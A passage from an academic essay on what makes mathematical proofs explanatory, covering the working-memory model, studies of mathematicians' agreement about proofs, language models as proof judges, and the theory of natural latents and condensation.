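An ontic theorist could accept every step of the derivation except the last. Human colour vision helps explain why people are good at spotting ripe fruit, but that doesn't make ripeness a fact about human vision. Similarly, memory might explain why people benefit from characterising properties, while the property itself is what makes a proof explanatory. The ontic theorist could even use the derivation to answer Friedman, since it shows how explanations give understanding.

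Inglis and Mejía-Ramos anticipate this reply. They ask why understanding from a characterising property should be special, when a reader could gain the same understanding through salience or in some other way. This is a serious difficulty for Steiner and Lange, who each single out one kind of feature, but less so for an ontic theorist who accepts several kinds.

The derivation may be more damaging to the evidence for ontic accounts. Philosophers have mostly defended these accounts by presenting proofs and relying on readers to agree about which ones explain. If those judgements reflect how much a proof helps a reader with our kind of memory, we would make them whether or not proofs also had an objective power to explain. The judgements would then be weak evidence for that power, though this would not show that it doesn't exist.

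### Is the definition circular?

Wilkenfeld's definition uses the word "explain", since it requires the speaker to intend to explain or to cause understanding. He defends this on the grounds that the word appears only as part of what the speaker intends. He allows that anyone who doubts that explaining has to be intentional can drop this requirement.

Another worry is that we may be able to identify the "right way" of causing understanding only as the way explanations do it, in which case the definition would not reduce explanation to anything else. Wilkenfeld would prefer a reduction, but he thinks an illuminating account without one "would hardly be a disaster".

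The most serious worry is that understanding may depend on explanation. Strevens and Khalifa define understanding by correct explanation, so combining their theories with Wilkenfeld's would be circular. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos choose Kelp's theory because they need one that doesn't appeal to explanation. But Kelp says that a person's knowledge is maximally well-connected when her beliefs rest on one another in a way that reflects what she knows about which facts explain or support which others. So the ideal Inglis and Mejía-Ramos use to measure understanding already includes facts about what explains what.

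Defenders of the ideal could drop the explanatory relations and keep only the support relations, such as one statement following from another. But sixteen separate divisions support the theorem about calculator numbers as firmly as the better proof does, so the ideal would no longer favour the better proof. Alternatively, they could say that some facts explain others independently of any reader, and that a proof explains to a reader when it helps her grasp those relations. This avoids circularity but concedes the ontic theorist's central point.

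A third option is to define understanding by what a person can do. In Wilkenfeld's own theory, as Kelp describes it, someone understands a thing if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in small ways to draw useful inferences about it. This doesn't mention explanation, but Kelp objects that it is too generous. Someone might invent a detailed story in which Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants on the sea floor, and reason fluently with it, without understanding elephants any better. Wilkenfeld might require the representation to be accurate or well-founded, and that requirement need not mention explanation either. So the definition can avoid circularity, though probably not with the theory of understanding that Inglis and Mejía-Ramos chose.

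### A reader with a much larger working memory

Suppose a reader has the same schemas as a human mathematician but can hold thousands of items in mind at once. Under the model, pictures should help her less, because a second channel matters only when a proof threatens to overload the reader. She should also need less grouping in an ordinary proof, and she could survey a list of cases too long for us. But she would still need grouping for a large enough proof, such as one of 17 million lines.

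Some preferences should hardly change. She would still benefit from cues, because she would still have to find the relevant schemas in long-term memory. She would also still have no schema for the largest prime.

The calculator numbers show that explanatory features don't matter only because human memory is limited. A reader who held all sixteen divisions in mind together would learn nothing from them about 135531, which is not a calculator number because 1, 3 and 5 don't lie in a line on the keypad. The better proof covers 135531 because 1, 3 and 5 go up by equal steps: 135531 = 1,221 × 111, which is divisible by 37. She might work this out for herself, but then she would have found the better proof. Its advantage comes partly from what it contains, so it would remain for a reader with unlimited working memory.

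The advantage would disappear for a reader who already knew everything, like the omniscient being Kelp imagines. If explaining means improving someone's understanding, nobody could explain anything to this being. But an ontic theorist would say that some proofs remain explanatory even though the being has nothing to learn from them.

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos propose reducing mathematicians' available working memory by asking them to produce random numbers while they read one proof, and letting them read another undisturbed. They predict that mathematicians will rate the first proof as less explanatory. An ontic theorist would expect this too, since distracted people notice less. A sharper test would compare proofs with and without a shared pattern. If the pattern helps by saving working memory, distraction should lower the ratings more for the proof without it.

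## Do mathematicians agree on which proofs explain?

An experiment that distracts mathematicians can test the memory model only if their ratings of how well proofs explain reflect more than personal taste. Philosophers such as Steiner, Resnik and Kushner make a similar assumption when they expect readers to agree about their example proofs. Hafner and Mancosu relied on the judgement of one mathematician, Brumfiel.

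Researchers have tested the assumption by asking mathematicians, and two kinds of study seem to give opposite answers.

### Rating one proof at a time

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently refereed or read. They rated on a five-point scale how accurately each of 80 adjectives, including "deep", "tedious" and "explanatory", described the proof. Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis, which groups adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying dimension. They found four dimensions on which proofs vary: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

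"Explanatory" didn't fit neatly into any of the four dimensions. A loading measures how closely an adjective goes with a dimension, from −1 to 1. "Explanatory" had loadings of 0.37 for precision, 0.31 for utility, −0.31 for intricacy and 0.10 for aesthetics. So mathematicians were somewhat more likely to call a proof explanatory if they also found it precise, useful and not intricate. "Enlightening" seems to mean nearly the same thing, but its loading on aesthetics was 0.53.

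These results are about how mathematicians use words. They can't show whether mathematicians agree, because everyone rated a proof of their own choosing.

In a second study, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein therefore gave 112 mathematicians the same proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, which says that if finitely many points in the plane don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof takes all the lines through at least two of the points, and picks the line and the point off it that are closest together. If that line contained a third point, one of the points on it would be closer to another of the lines, which is impossible. The proof comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of supposedly perfect proofs whose editors call this one "simply the best".

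The mathematicians in Inglis and Aberdein's study disagreed widely about one proof, which they rated on 20 adjectives, including four each for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. About 60% rated it below the midpoint for aesthetics and 32% above. Inglis and Aberdein sorted the participants into three groups. The largest, with 51 people, found the proof attractive, precise, useful and not intricate. Another 25 found it useful but gave it low scores on everything else, and the remaining 36 gave it low scores throughout. Neither research area nor career stage was a statistically significant predictor of the ratings.

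"Explanatory" was not among the 20 adjectives. Inglis and Aberdein inferred that mathematicians would disagree about it too, because a combination of the four dimensions approximates it. But the four dimensions account for only about a third of the variation in "explanatory" (the sum of its squared loadings, since the dimensions are independent). The 112 mathematicians could therefore have disagreed about how beautiful and precise the proof is and still have agreed about how well it explains.

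### Comparing proofs in pairs

Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked mathematicians about explanation directly in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (2021). They used comparative judgement, a method developed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, in which each judge sees two items and picks the one that has more of some quality. The method relies on people being more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate each one alone. For example, people judge more consistently which of two rooms is hotter than what the temperature of either room is.

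The researchers took nine arguments from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*, all for the proposition that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x = 1 or x = 4. Sixteen mathematicians at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University each compared 20 randomly chosen pairs, which gave 760 judgements. The researchers wanted judgements that would fit an ontic account, so they asked the mathematicians to pick the argument that best explains why the proposition holds, and not to focus on how a particular audience might receive it.

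The Bradley–Terry model converts such choices into scores. It gives each proof i a score βᵢ and assumes that the probability of a judge preferring proof i to proof j is

P(i over j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

A computer then finds the scores that best fit the judges' choices. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. For example, the proof called "Elementary" scored 1.52 and the one called "Two-column" scored −0.18. The model's probability that a judge prefers Elementary to Two-column is e^1.52 / (e^1.52 + e^−0.18) = 4.572 / (4.572 + 0.835), or about 0.85.

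| Proof | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges and factorises the equation, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 and shows that y is 0 or 3 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Checks 1 and 4, then shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the equation fails if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
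| Two-column | Gives the Elementary argument in more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Finds the roots from a series expansion | −0.25 |
| Visual | Deforms a cube of side x into a box with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Finds the roots approximately, with a computer | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, the researchers split the Auckland judges at random into two groups of eight, calculated scores from each group and correlated the two sets. They repeated this 1,000 times. The average correlation was 0.882, where 1 would mean that the groups agreed perfectly and 0 that their scores were unrelated. It was 0.910 for the Rutgers judges and 0.947 for all 38 judges together. Pure and applied mathematicians also produced very similar scores.

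These correlations are between groups, and individuals may agree less. Under the model, about one judge in seven would prefer Two-column to Elementary, and judges would split 57% to 43% between Elementary and One-line. The Visual and Experimental arguments also account for about two-thirds of the variance in the scores, and the researchers say it is debatable whether these two are proofs. If the judges had agreed only that these two explain badly, the correlation could still have been fairly high.

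### What the ranking contradicts

Philosophers often use pictures as examples of explanatory proofs, but the judges ranked the Visual proof second from last. This may be partly because the box has no volume when x is 1 or 4, so the picture shows nothing at the two values the proposition is about.

Many writers since Arnauld and Nicole have thought that proofs by contradiction explain poorly, and the memory model of Inglis and Mejía-Ramos predicts the same. But in the study by Mejía Ramos and colleagues, the proof by contradiction ranked fourth of nine. Based on the scores, a judge would prefer it to the Visual proof 94% of the time. They caution that one example of each type isn't enough to show how mathematicians regard the whole type.

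Lange predicted that if a result has no striking feature, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof. The solutions of this equation look about as ordinary as the value of his integral, yet the judges made consistent choices. But they had to pick one argument from each pair and could not answer that neither explained anything. Lange could say that they chose the clearer proof. Their agreement about which arguments explain better is compatible with thinking that none of the nine explains anything.

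The gap between the scores for Elementary and Two-column is the result hardest to reconcile with ontic accounts. Both proofs rewrite the equation as x³ − 6x² + 9x − 4 = 0, split 9x into 5x + 4x, and factorise to get (x² − 5x + 4)(x − 1) = 0. The researchers regard them as the same argument with different amounts of detail. If the judges had ignored readers, as the instructions seemed to require, the two should have scored about the same. They would presumably also tie on Wilhelm's measure of simplicity, which counts the lines of a fully formal version.

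The researchers suspect that the extra detail gets in the way of expert readers. Educational psychologists have found that guidance that helps beginners can disrupt people who know more, which they call the expertise-reversal effect. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports a similar complaint from several referees for First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, who found that the AI-written solutions often explained routine steps exhaustively and glossed over the new and interesting parts.

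An ontic theorist could rightly answer that the amount of detail is a property of the text, but would still have to say why less detail makes a better explanation for every reader. Giving both versions to beginners could test whether it does. If they preferred Two-column, whether its level of detail is a virtue would depend on the audience.

### Why the two kinds of study seem to conflict

A strict teacher and a generous one may give the same essay 50 and 70, yet put the whole class in the same order. Inglis and Aberdein's second study resembles asking many teachers to mark one essay, while the 2021 study resembles asking them to rank nine. The first method would show disagreement and the second agreement even if the teachers had the same opinions.

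Research on mathematical beauty supports this explanation. In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023) asked 31 British mathematicians to compare the beauty of eight proofs, five of them from the same collection as the Sylvester–Gallai proof. The correlation between scores from random halves of the judges was 0.643, lower than the figures for explanation, though each judge made only eight comparisons. This is still considerable agreement about a quality on which the mathematicians in Inglis and Aberdein's second study had been deeply divided. For 20 equations, scores from British and Chinese mathematicians had a correlation of 0.846.

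Strictness probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. It can't easily account for why 25 mathematicians found the Sylvester–Gallai proof useful but unattractive while 51 others found it both useful and attractive. These mathematicians may have differed in background or in what they wanted from the proof, as the contextual account of Delarivière and colleagues would allow.

Such differences are unlikely to appear in the 2021 study, because any research mathematician can solve a cubic equation that factorises. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suggest that the judges may have pictured a typical student despite the instructions, and that they would all have pictured much the same one. If so, mathematicians should agree less about proofs in specialised subjects. For a paper like the one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a judge's answer might depend mainly on whether they already know the techniques.

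Evans, Mejía‑Ramos and Inglis (2023) collected ten explanations from ten mathematicians, and had 16 mathematicians and 32 undergraduates make 320 paired comparisons each. Both groups judged reliably, and their assessments were largely consistent. So agreement doesn't require a research career, though undergraduates have already spent years learning from mathematicians what a good explanation looks like.

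### Language models as judges

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare language models' judgements of mathematics with people's, but on qualities other than explanation:

- In *PriorProof* (2026), the best model agreed with the majority of human raters on 60 of 76 pairs of proofs, or 79%, about which technique was more novel. When the researchers ran it again with the same settings, it changed its decision on 17 of 100 presentations.
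- *ProofJudge* (2026) tests six models on 218 pairs of formal proofs from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean. Each pair consists of a first version and the revision that reviewers accepted, and a model agrees with the reviewers if it scores the accepted version higher.
- *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares how people and models rate the difficulty of maths problems. The ratings of Mixtral 8×7B, an older model, were about twice as far from people's ratings as those of two halves of the human group were from each other.
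- *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) concludes that the best cheap models match the most advanced ones at judging whether a proof is correct.

Reviewers may accept a revision because it is shorter or more general, and a correct proof may explain nothing, so we can't tell from these results whether models and mathematicians agree about explanation. One could easily find out by giving models the nine proofs and the instructions from 2021. But language models learn from mathematicians' writing, including their remarks about which proofs are illuminating, so a model that reproduced the ranking might only have learned mathematicians' tastes.

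### Objective or widely shared?

Agreement between people doesn't establish that a judgement is true. Nearly everyone sees the Moon as larger near the horizon than overhead, but it isn't. Inglis and Aberdein therefore distinguish whether people broadly share a judgement from whether it reports a matter of fact. Mathematicians could all be wrong in the same way, or could disagree about something that has a right answer. They doubt that this distinction matters for explanation, and ask how a proof could be explanatory if no mathematician finds it so, though an ontic account allows this.

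There are at least three possible reasons for the agreement found in 2021. The better proofs may objectively explain more, the judges may have learned the same standards, or they may have the same kind of mind. Each would produce a high correlation, so a larger survey of the same kind would not show which is right.

Comparing people who learned mathematics in different ways would help show what training contributes. Sa and colleagues partly did this by comparing British and Chinese mathematicians, although the two groups may belong to a single international mathematical culture. Their British undergraduates also agreed with the British mathematicians about the equations, with a correlation of 0.781. In her doctoral thesis, Sa found that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes them beautiful, so they are probably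 not all applying one explicit standard. *The Aesthetics of Mathematical Explanation* reports that laypeople who matched simple mathematical arguments to piano pieces or landscape paintings agreed with one another more than chance would predict. That suggests that people share some responses to mathematical arguments without mathematical training, though this task is very different from judging which proof explains. A stronger test would be to teach two groups of beginners with different styles of proof and see whether their judgements diverge.

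The case for shared cognition would be stronger if judgements varied with how hard a text is to take in. Stewart, Singmann and colleagues had one group rate the quality of explanations and tracked another group's eye movements as they read the same explanations (*Tracking the eye of the beholder*). The ratings strongly predicted how easily the second group read the explanations. An ontic theorist might reply that good explanations are easier to read because they are good. The distraction experiment would be more informative, because it changes what readers can hold in mind without changing the proof.

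Evidence for an objective property would have to come from readers who share neither our training nor our memory. Suppose a machine learned mathematics without human writing and had a very different kind of memory. We could give it several proofs of the same theorem and measure how much each helped it prove related theorems. If the proofs that helped it most were also the ones mathematicians find most explanatory, human training and memory could not account for the match. The match might still reflect limits that all learners have, such as having to search a large store of knowledge for the relevant part.

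## Would any good model of the world contain concepts that people share?

A machine that learned without any human writing might still develop some of our concepts if the world makes those concepts more useful than others. John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that keeps only the information needed for certain predictions. According to *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), an essay critical of the hypothesis, Wentworth calls some abstractions natural because he expects very different minds to come to use them.

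If he is right, we might be able to define intelligibility without studying people. We would find the natural concepts by looking at the statistics of the world, and count a result as intelligible if it uses only those concepts. People could follow the result because they would already have the concepts or could pick them up, like any other good learner.

### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is partly about the world. A spinning gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but from across the room only a few facts about it matter, such as where it is and how fast it turns. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) explain Wentworth's reason in *Natural Abstractions*. Things mostly affect their neighbours, so information about one atom's exact motion would have to pass through many layers of other matter, and noise destroys it on the way. Information about the gear's speed survives because any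 small patch of the metal is enough to estimate it.

The claim about learners is that many different cognitive systems settle on the same summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner divide this into three claims. The first is that each system tracks part of a small common stock of information, so one may track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks a particular atom. The second is that the concepts in the stock are roughly discrete, so speed and temperature are natural but an arbitrary mixture, such as temperature plus three times speed, is not. The third is that a general-purpose learner can acquire any of these concepts when it needs to, as someone who has never seen snow will form the concept after a few examples.

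Human concepts also have to be among the natural ones. Otherwise different machines might summarise the world in the same way and still be unintelligible to us.

It isn't clear which learners the hypothesis covers. Wentworth's guess, as Chan, Lang and Jenner report it, is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which presumably includes brains and neural networks. But if we can always exclude a system that fails to converge, nothing could count against the hypothesis. We can test empirically whether people and machines converge in practice, and there is also a mathematical result about when they would have to.

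### Two agents with the same predictions

Two models can make the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine emphasised. So even if a machine predicts the world as well as we do, we can't infer that it has our concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two such models must still share something.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of two observable quantities, X1 and X2. These could be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2. Each uses a latent variable, a quantity that is inferred but not observed, to explain why X1 and X2 are related. Alice's latent, A, might be the temperature of the gas, and Bob's latent, B, might be something she has never thought of.

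Alice wants to be sure that B determines A, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of hers. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses. Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent once we know the latent. For Alice's latent, this means that P(X1, X2 | A) = P(X1 | A) × P(X2 | A).
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone. For Alice's latent, this means that A = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

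Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Temperature is a good approximate example. We can estimate it very precisely from either region of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives us almost no further information about the other.

Their main theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of X1 and X2 and whose latents, A and B, both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that B determines A, whatever Bob's latent is, if and only if A is a natural latent.

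To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we know the value of B. Because B satisfies mediation, X1 and X2 are then independent, and so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) both always equal A, and two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they don't vary. So once we know B, A can have only one value.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X1 itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, because X1 no longer varies once we know it. He could also use X2. If A has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it has to be a function of X1 and a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition.

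So if both agents use natural latents for the same observables, each latent determines the other. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains at least the information in it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that systems which must pass their predictions through a narrow channel will tend to represent natural latents. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because it assumes that Bob already has a suitable model and leaves open how he learned it. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that Wentworth's earlier theorems didn't show that learners converge, and the objection still applies.

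### An example with three coins

Suppose two local newspapers carry the same national story, and each also carries a local story of its own. Let S stand for the national story and N1 and N2 for the local ones, where all three are independent fair coin tosses written as 0 or 1. The newspapers are the two observables, X1 = (S, N1) and X2 = (S, N2).

S is a natural latent. It is redundant because we can read it off either newspaper. It also satisfies mediation, because X1 and X2 are independent given S. If S is 0, then X1 is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (0, 1), and so is X2. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. The same holds if S is 1.

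Suppose Alice uses the whole first newspaper, (S, N1), as her latent. It satisfies mediation, because X1 doesn't vary once we know the latent. But we can't work out N1 from the second newspaper, so the latent isn't redundant. If Bob's latent is X2, he can't recover Alice's.

A constant, such as the number 7, has the opposite problem. Anyone can work it out from either newspaper, but it doesn't explain why the newspapers agree. Even given the number 7, X1 = (0, 0) never occurs with X2 = (1, 0), whereas this combination would occur one time in sixteen if X1 and X2 were independent and their individual probabilities were unchanged.

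The table gives the size of each failure in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

| Latent | Information X1 and X2 still share, given the latent | Most uncertainty about the latent after seeing one newspaper | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (S, N1) | 0 | 1 | No |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | No |

We can also show directly that any mediating latent B must determine S. Let p be the probability that S is 0 given some value of B. The newspapers' reports are independent given B, so the first reports 0 and the second reports 1 with probability p(1 − p). The newspapers never disagree about the national story, so this probability must be zero. That means p is 0 or 1, and B fixes S.

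The theorem guarantees that Bob could work out what Alice means by S, but he may still not have a separate concept of it. Let U be 1 if S and N1 differ and 0 if they are the same, and suppose that his latent is the pair (U, N1). U and N1 together determine S, but neither gives any information about it on its own.

### Allowing for error

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with error terms. Let H(A | B) be the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B. Let ε_med be the information that X1 and X2 still share given B, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about A that remains after seeing X1 alone or X2 alone. Then

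H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

One of the two ε_red terms bounds the uncertainty about A that remains after seeing X1. The rest of the bound limits how much someone who already knows B could learn about A from X1. They can learn no more than the information X1 and X2 share given B, which is at most ε_med, plus the uncertainty about A that remains after seeing X2, which is at most ε_red.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the coin's bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because she can usually guess it from the second batch. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain, almost all from cases in which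 the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority side. The actual uncertainty is at most 0.058 bits, because the first batch leaves no uncertainty about its own majority.

The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. It is quite poor if we treat 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 observables, but it improves if we treat them as two batches of 500.

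The error terms partly address another criticism by Chan, Lang and Jenner, that Wentworth's earlier results were about infinite distance, where most useful concepts disappear. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed finite approximations, and the 2025 theorem applies to finite systems.

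### What Alice assumes about Bob

The theorem applies to Bob only if he divides what he observes into the same X1 and X2 as Alice, assigns the same probabilities to them, and has latents that account for the whole relationship between X1 and X2. These conditions are a model of the reader, though a much simpler one than a theory of working memory, and they include nothing about memory, attention or training. So natural latents are better evidence for the no-psychology claim, that we can describe the audience without a theory of how it thinks, than for the no-audience claim.

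Agreement about predictions is a strong requirement for communication. A student who expects heavy stones to fall much faster than light ones doesn't assign the same probabilities as her teacher, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the teacher's concept of gravity will translate into hers. New results often change what readers expect, so readers and authors often disagree at the outset. Wentworth and Lorell require only that Alice and Bob agree about X1 and X2, so the two can disagree about everything else. An author could then use the concepts they share to explain something the reader didn't expect.

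*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence*, an overview that Chan, Lang and Jenner recommend, similarly concludes that how far AI systems' abstractions converge with ours will probably depend heavily on how closely their data and knowledge match ours.

The requirement that Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way matters just as much. In the newspaper example, we could divide the same three facts into Y1 = (S, N1) and Y2 = N2 without changing their probabilities. Y1 and Y2 are independent, so a constant is now a natural latent. S no longer is, because we can't work it out from Y2.

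Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If we describe the particles by their positions, we can tell which side they are on from either position alone. If we describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do, we can tell the side only from the centre of mass. So whether "being on the left" is a natural latent depends on the choice of variables, much as Kitcher's measure depends on a community's language.

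Wentworth replied that the structure of our universe strongly favours some ways of dividing it into variables. Things interact locally, so it makes sense to treat separate patches of space as separate variables, and it would be perverse to mix the states of five distant patches into one. How an agent describes each patch doesn't matter, because the description doesn't change the information in it. His critics answered that centre of mass and relative distance seem a reasonable description, even for many particles. Wentworth's reply has some force for everyday concepts, since any creature with senses gets its information from particular places at particular times. It is less helpful for proofs, which have no parts in space.

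### Translations that nobody can carry out

When Wentworth and Lorell prove that B determines A, they mean that only one value of A is compatible with each value of B. They leave open how hard it is to work out A from B. The product of two large primes, for example, determines those primes, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation. But finding the primes from the product may be practically impossible. If Alice thinks in terms of the primes and Bob in terms of the product, the theorem would treat their latents as equivalent, although Bob couldn't understand her.

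Chan, Lang and Jenner make this objection with a one-way permutation, a rearrangement that is easy to compute and extremely hard to undo. They point out that people who say different minds share concepts mean that the concepts would be recognisable and fairly easy to translate. The theorems rely on information theory, which takes no account of computing effort. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had already turned to how minds represent abstractions. The 2025 theorem guarantees translation only "in principle", and Wentworth and Lorell add that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

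The most damaging limitation for intelligibility is that the translation could take any amount of work. The axioms of mathematics determine every theorem that follows from them, but knowing the axioms doesn't make the theorems intelligible. A definition based on natural latents would have to limit how much work the translation takes, and then it would matter who is doing the work.

A natural latent can also be too big for a person to hold in mind. Suppose that S in the newspaper example is a million coin tosses instead of one. Both newspapers print all of them, so S is still redundant and still satisfies mediation. The DNA that trees of one species have in common is a similar case. One could recover it from any single tree, and it accounts for much of what the trees share, but no botanist thinks with the whole sequence. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow for this in their statement of the hypothesis,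 which says that people would pick up a natural abstraction once they met the thing it describes, unless it was too complex for the human brain. With that exception, the claim that people share the concepts of other learners depends on a fact about human cognition.

### When there is nothing to translate

Some systems have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that two observables have an exact natural latent if and only if some quantity is always the same in both and the observables are otherwise independent.

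If a report of a fair coin toss is wrong one time in ten, all four combinations of toss and report can happen, so the only quantity we can always work out from either one alone is a constant. Conditioning on a constant leaves the toss and the report dependent, so there is no exact natural latent. The obvious candidates for an approximate one aren't good either. If we use the toss itself as the latent, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it remain after we see the report. If we use a constant, the toss and the report still share about 0.53 bits of information. Yet people easily understand that a report is usually right.

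Many everyday concepts don't fit either, if we divide the world finely enough. No one can tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. In a draft of March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that we could ignore any one observable without losing information about the latent. "This is a dog" easily meets this condition, since ignoring one atom makes no difference. But the condition seems too weak for the concept of a dog, since we can recognise a dog from a small part of it. It also gave a weaker guarantee, that Bob's latent contains everything that Alice's implies about the observables, and even this needed a further assumption about how the two latents are related.

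Using natural latents is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to be intelligible. At best, natural latents might give authors a set of concepts that are likely to be safe to use, if they are also small and easy to compute.

### Organising answers to questions

A single latent is a poor model of a person's concepts, since we have many and they build on one another. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which has similar aims to Wentworth's, allows for many latents that each cover a different part of what we want to know. In *Condensation*, a review of the theory, Demski (2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions from a known list. The clerk's notebooks are labelled with the questions they help to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organise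 the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If the clerk has one notebook for each subject, both notebooks must include an explanation of differential equations, and the clerk has to carry that explanation twice when a visitor asks about both subjects. It is better to put the explanation in a third notebook labelled with both subjects.

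In the probabilistic version of the theory, the notebooks are latent variables and we measure their length in bits. We can apply this to the newspapers by letting the two questions be "What is in the first newspaper?" and "What is in the second?"

| Notebooks | Bits to answer the first question | Bits to answer the second | Bits to answer both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each newspaper | 2 | 2 | 4 |
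| A single notebook with everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate notebooks for S, N1 and N2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The answers contain 2 bits for one newspaper and 3 bits for both, so nobody could do better than the last row. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation. S gets its own notebook because it is useful for both questions. S is also the natural latent, and an exact natural latent always yields a perfect condensation in this way.

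Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements that are nearly perfect for the same questions must roughly correspond. Two people who organise their knowledge well would then have similar concepts and could translate between them. Demski writes in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) that a condensed store has "local relevance", meaning that one can answer typical questions from a small part of it. This would suit a reader with a small working memory, although the theory assumes nothing about memory.

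Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Suppose we toss two coins and the three questions are how the first landed, how the second landed and whether they match. Any two answers determine the third, so all three contain only 2 bits. But no two answers have information in common, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. If each answer has its own notebook, a visitor who asks all three questions has to read 3 bits, and if there is a single notebook, a visitor who asks only one question has to read 2 bits.

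Another of Demski's reservations is that the theory ignores how much computation the clerks need, since it assumes they can follow any instructions perfectly. One-way permutations reveal the same gap in the theory of natural latents. Demski also finds it artificial that visitors ask several questions at once, although the result about agreement depends on this.

Eisenstat avoids calling the questions observations because, as Demski explains, dividing what we observe into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, since it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what different agents have in common without assuming this. Demski thinks the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this difference, because once we fix the questions there can be a single correct set of latents, up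 to relabelling. But we have to choose the questions, and different audiences ask different ones. Resnik and Kushner made a similar point about proofs, arguing that whether a proof explains depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Concepts in mathematics

Chan, Lang and Jenner note that the theory of natural abstractions doesn't directly cover mathematical concepts. They suggest that a mathematical concept might become natural when the world contains many instances of it, as with the Fibonacci numbers. This suggestion wouldn't cover the concepts in most proofs.

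Probability is an awkward tool here because an ideal reasoner gives every provable theorem a probability of 1, which leaves no uncertainty for a latent to explain. If Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners and the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is right, a variable that records whether the hypothesis is true is a constant for both of them. Real mathematicians are uncertain about such theorems, but a model of their uncertainty would have to include what they find hard to work out.

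Condensation also has an algorithmic version, which may suit proofs better. As Demski describes it, the answers are particular texts, and we count the length of the notebooks, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Suppose the visitors ask for proofs of two theorems, and each proof needs 5 pages of its own and the same 10-page lemma. If each proof has one notebook, the clerk carries 30 pages for a visitor who wants both. If the lemma has its own notebook, the clerk carries 20 pages for both proofs and still 15 for one.

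This gives a reason, independent of how mathematicians think, to state a lemma separately, and it resembles Kitcher's idea that understanding comes from using the same pattern repeatedly. However, Eisenstat's paper develops the probabilistic version, so his result about agreement doesn't automatically apply here. The clerk can also read anything without effort, so a library of proofs could have the best possible score even if every notebook in it were as hard for people to read as Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean.

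## Do people and machines in fact arrive at the same concepts?

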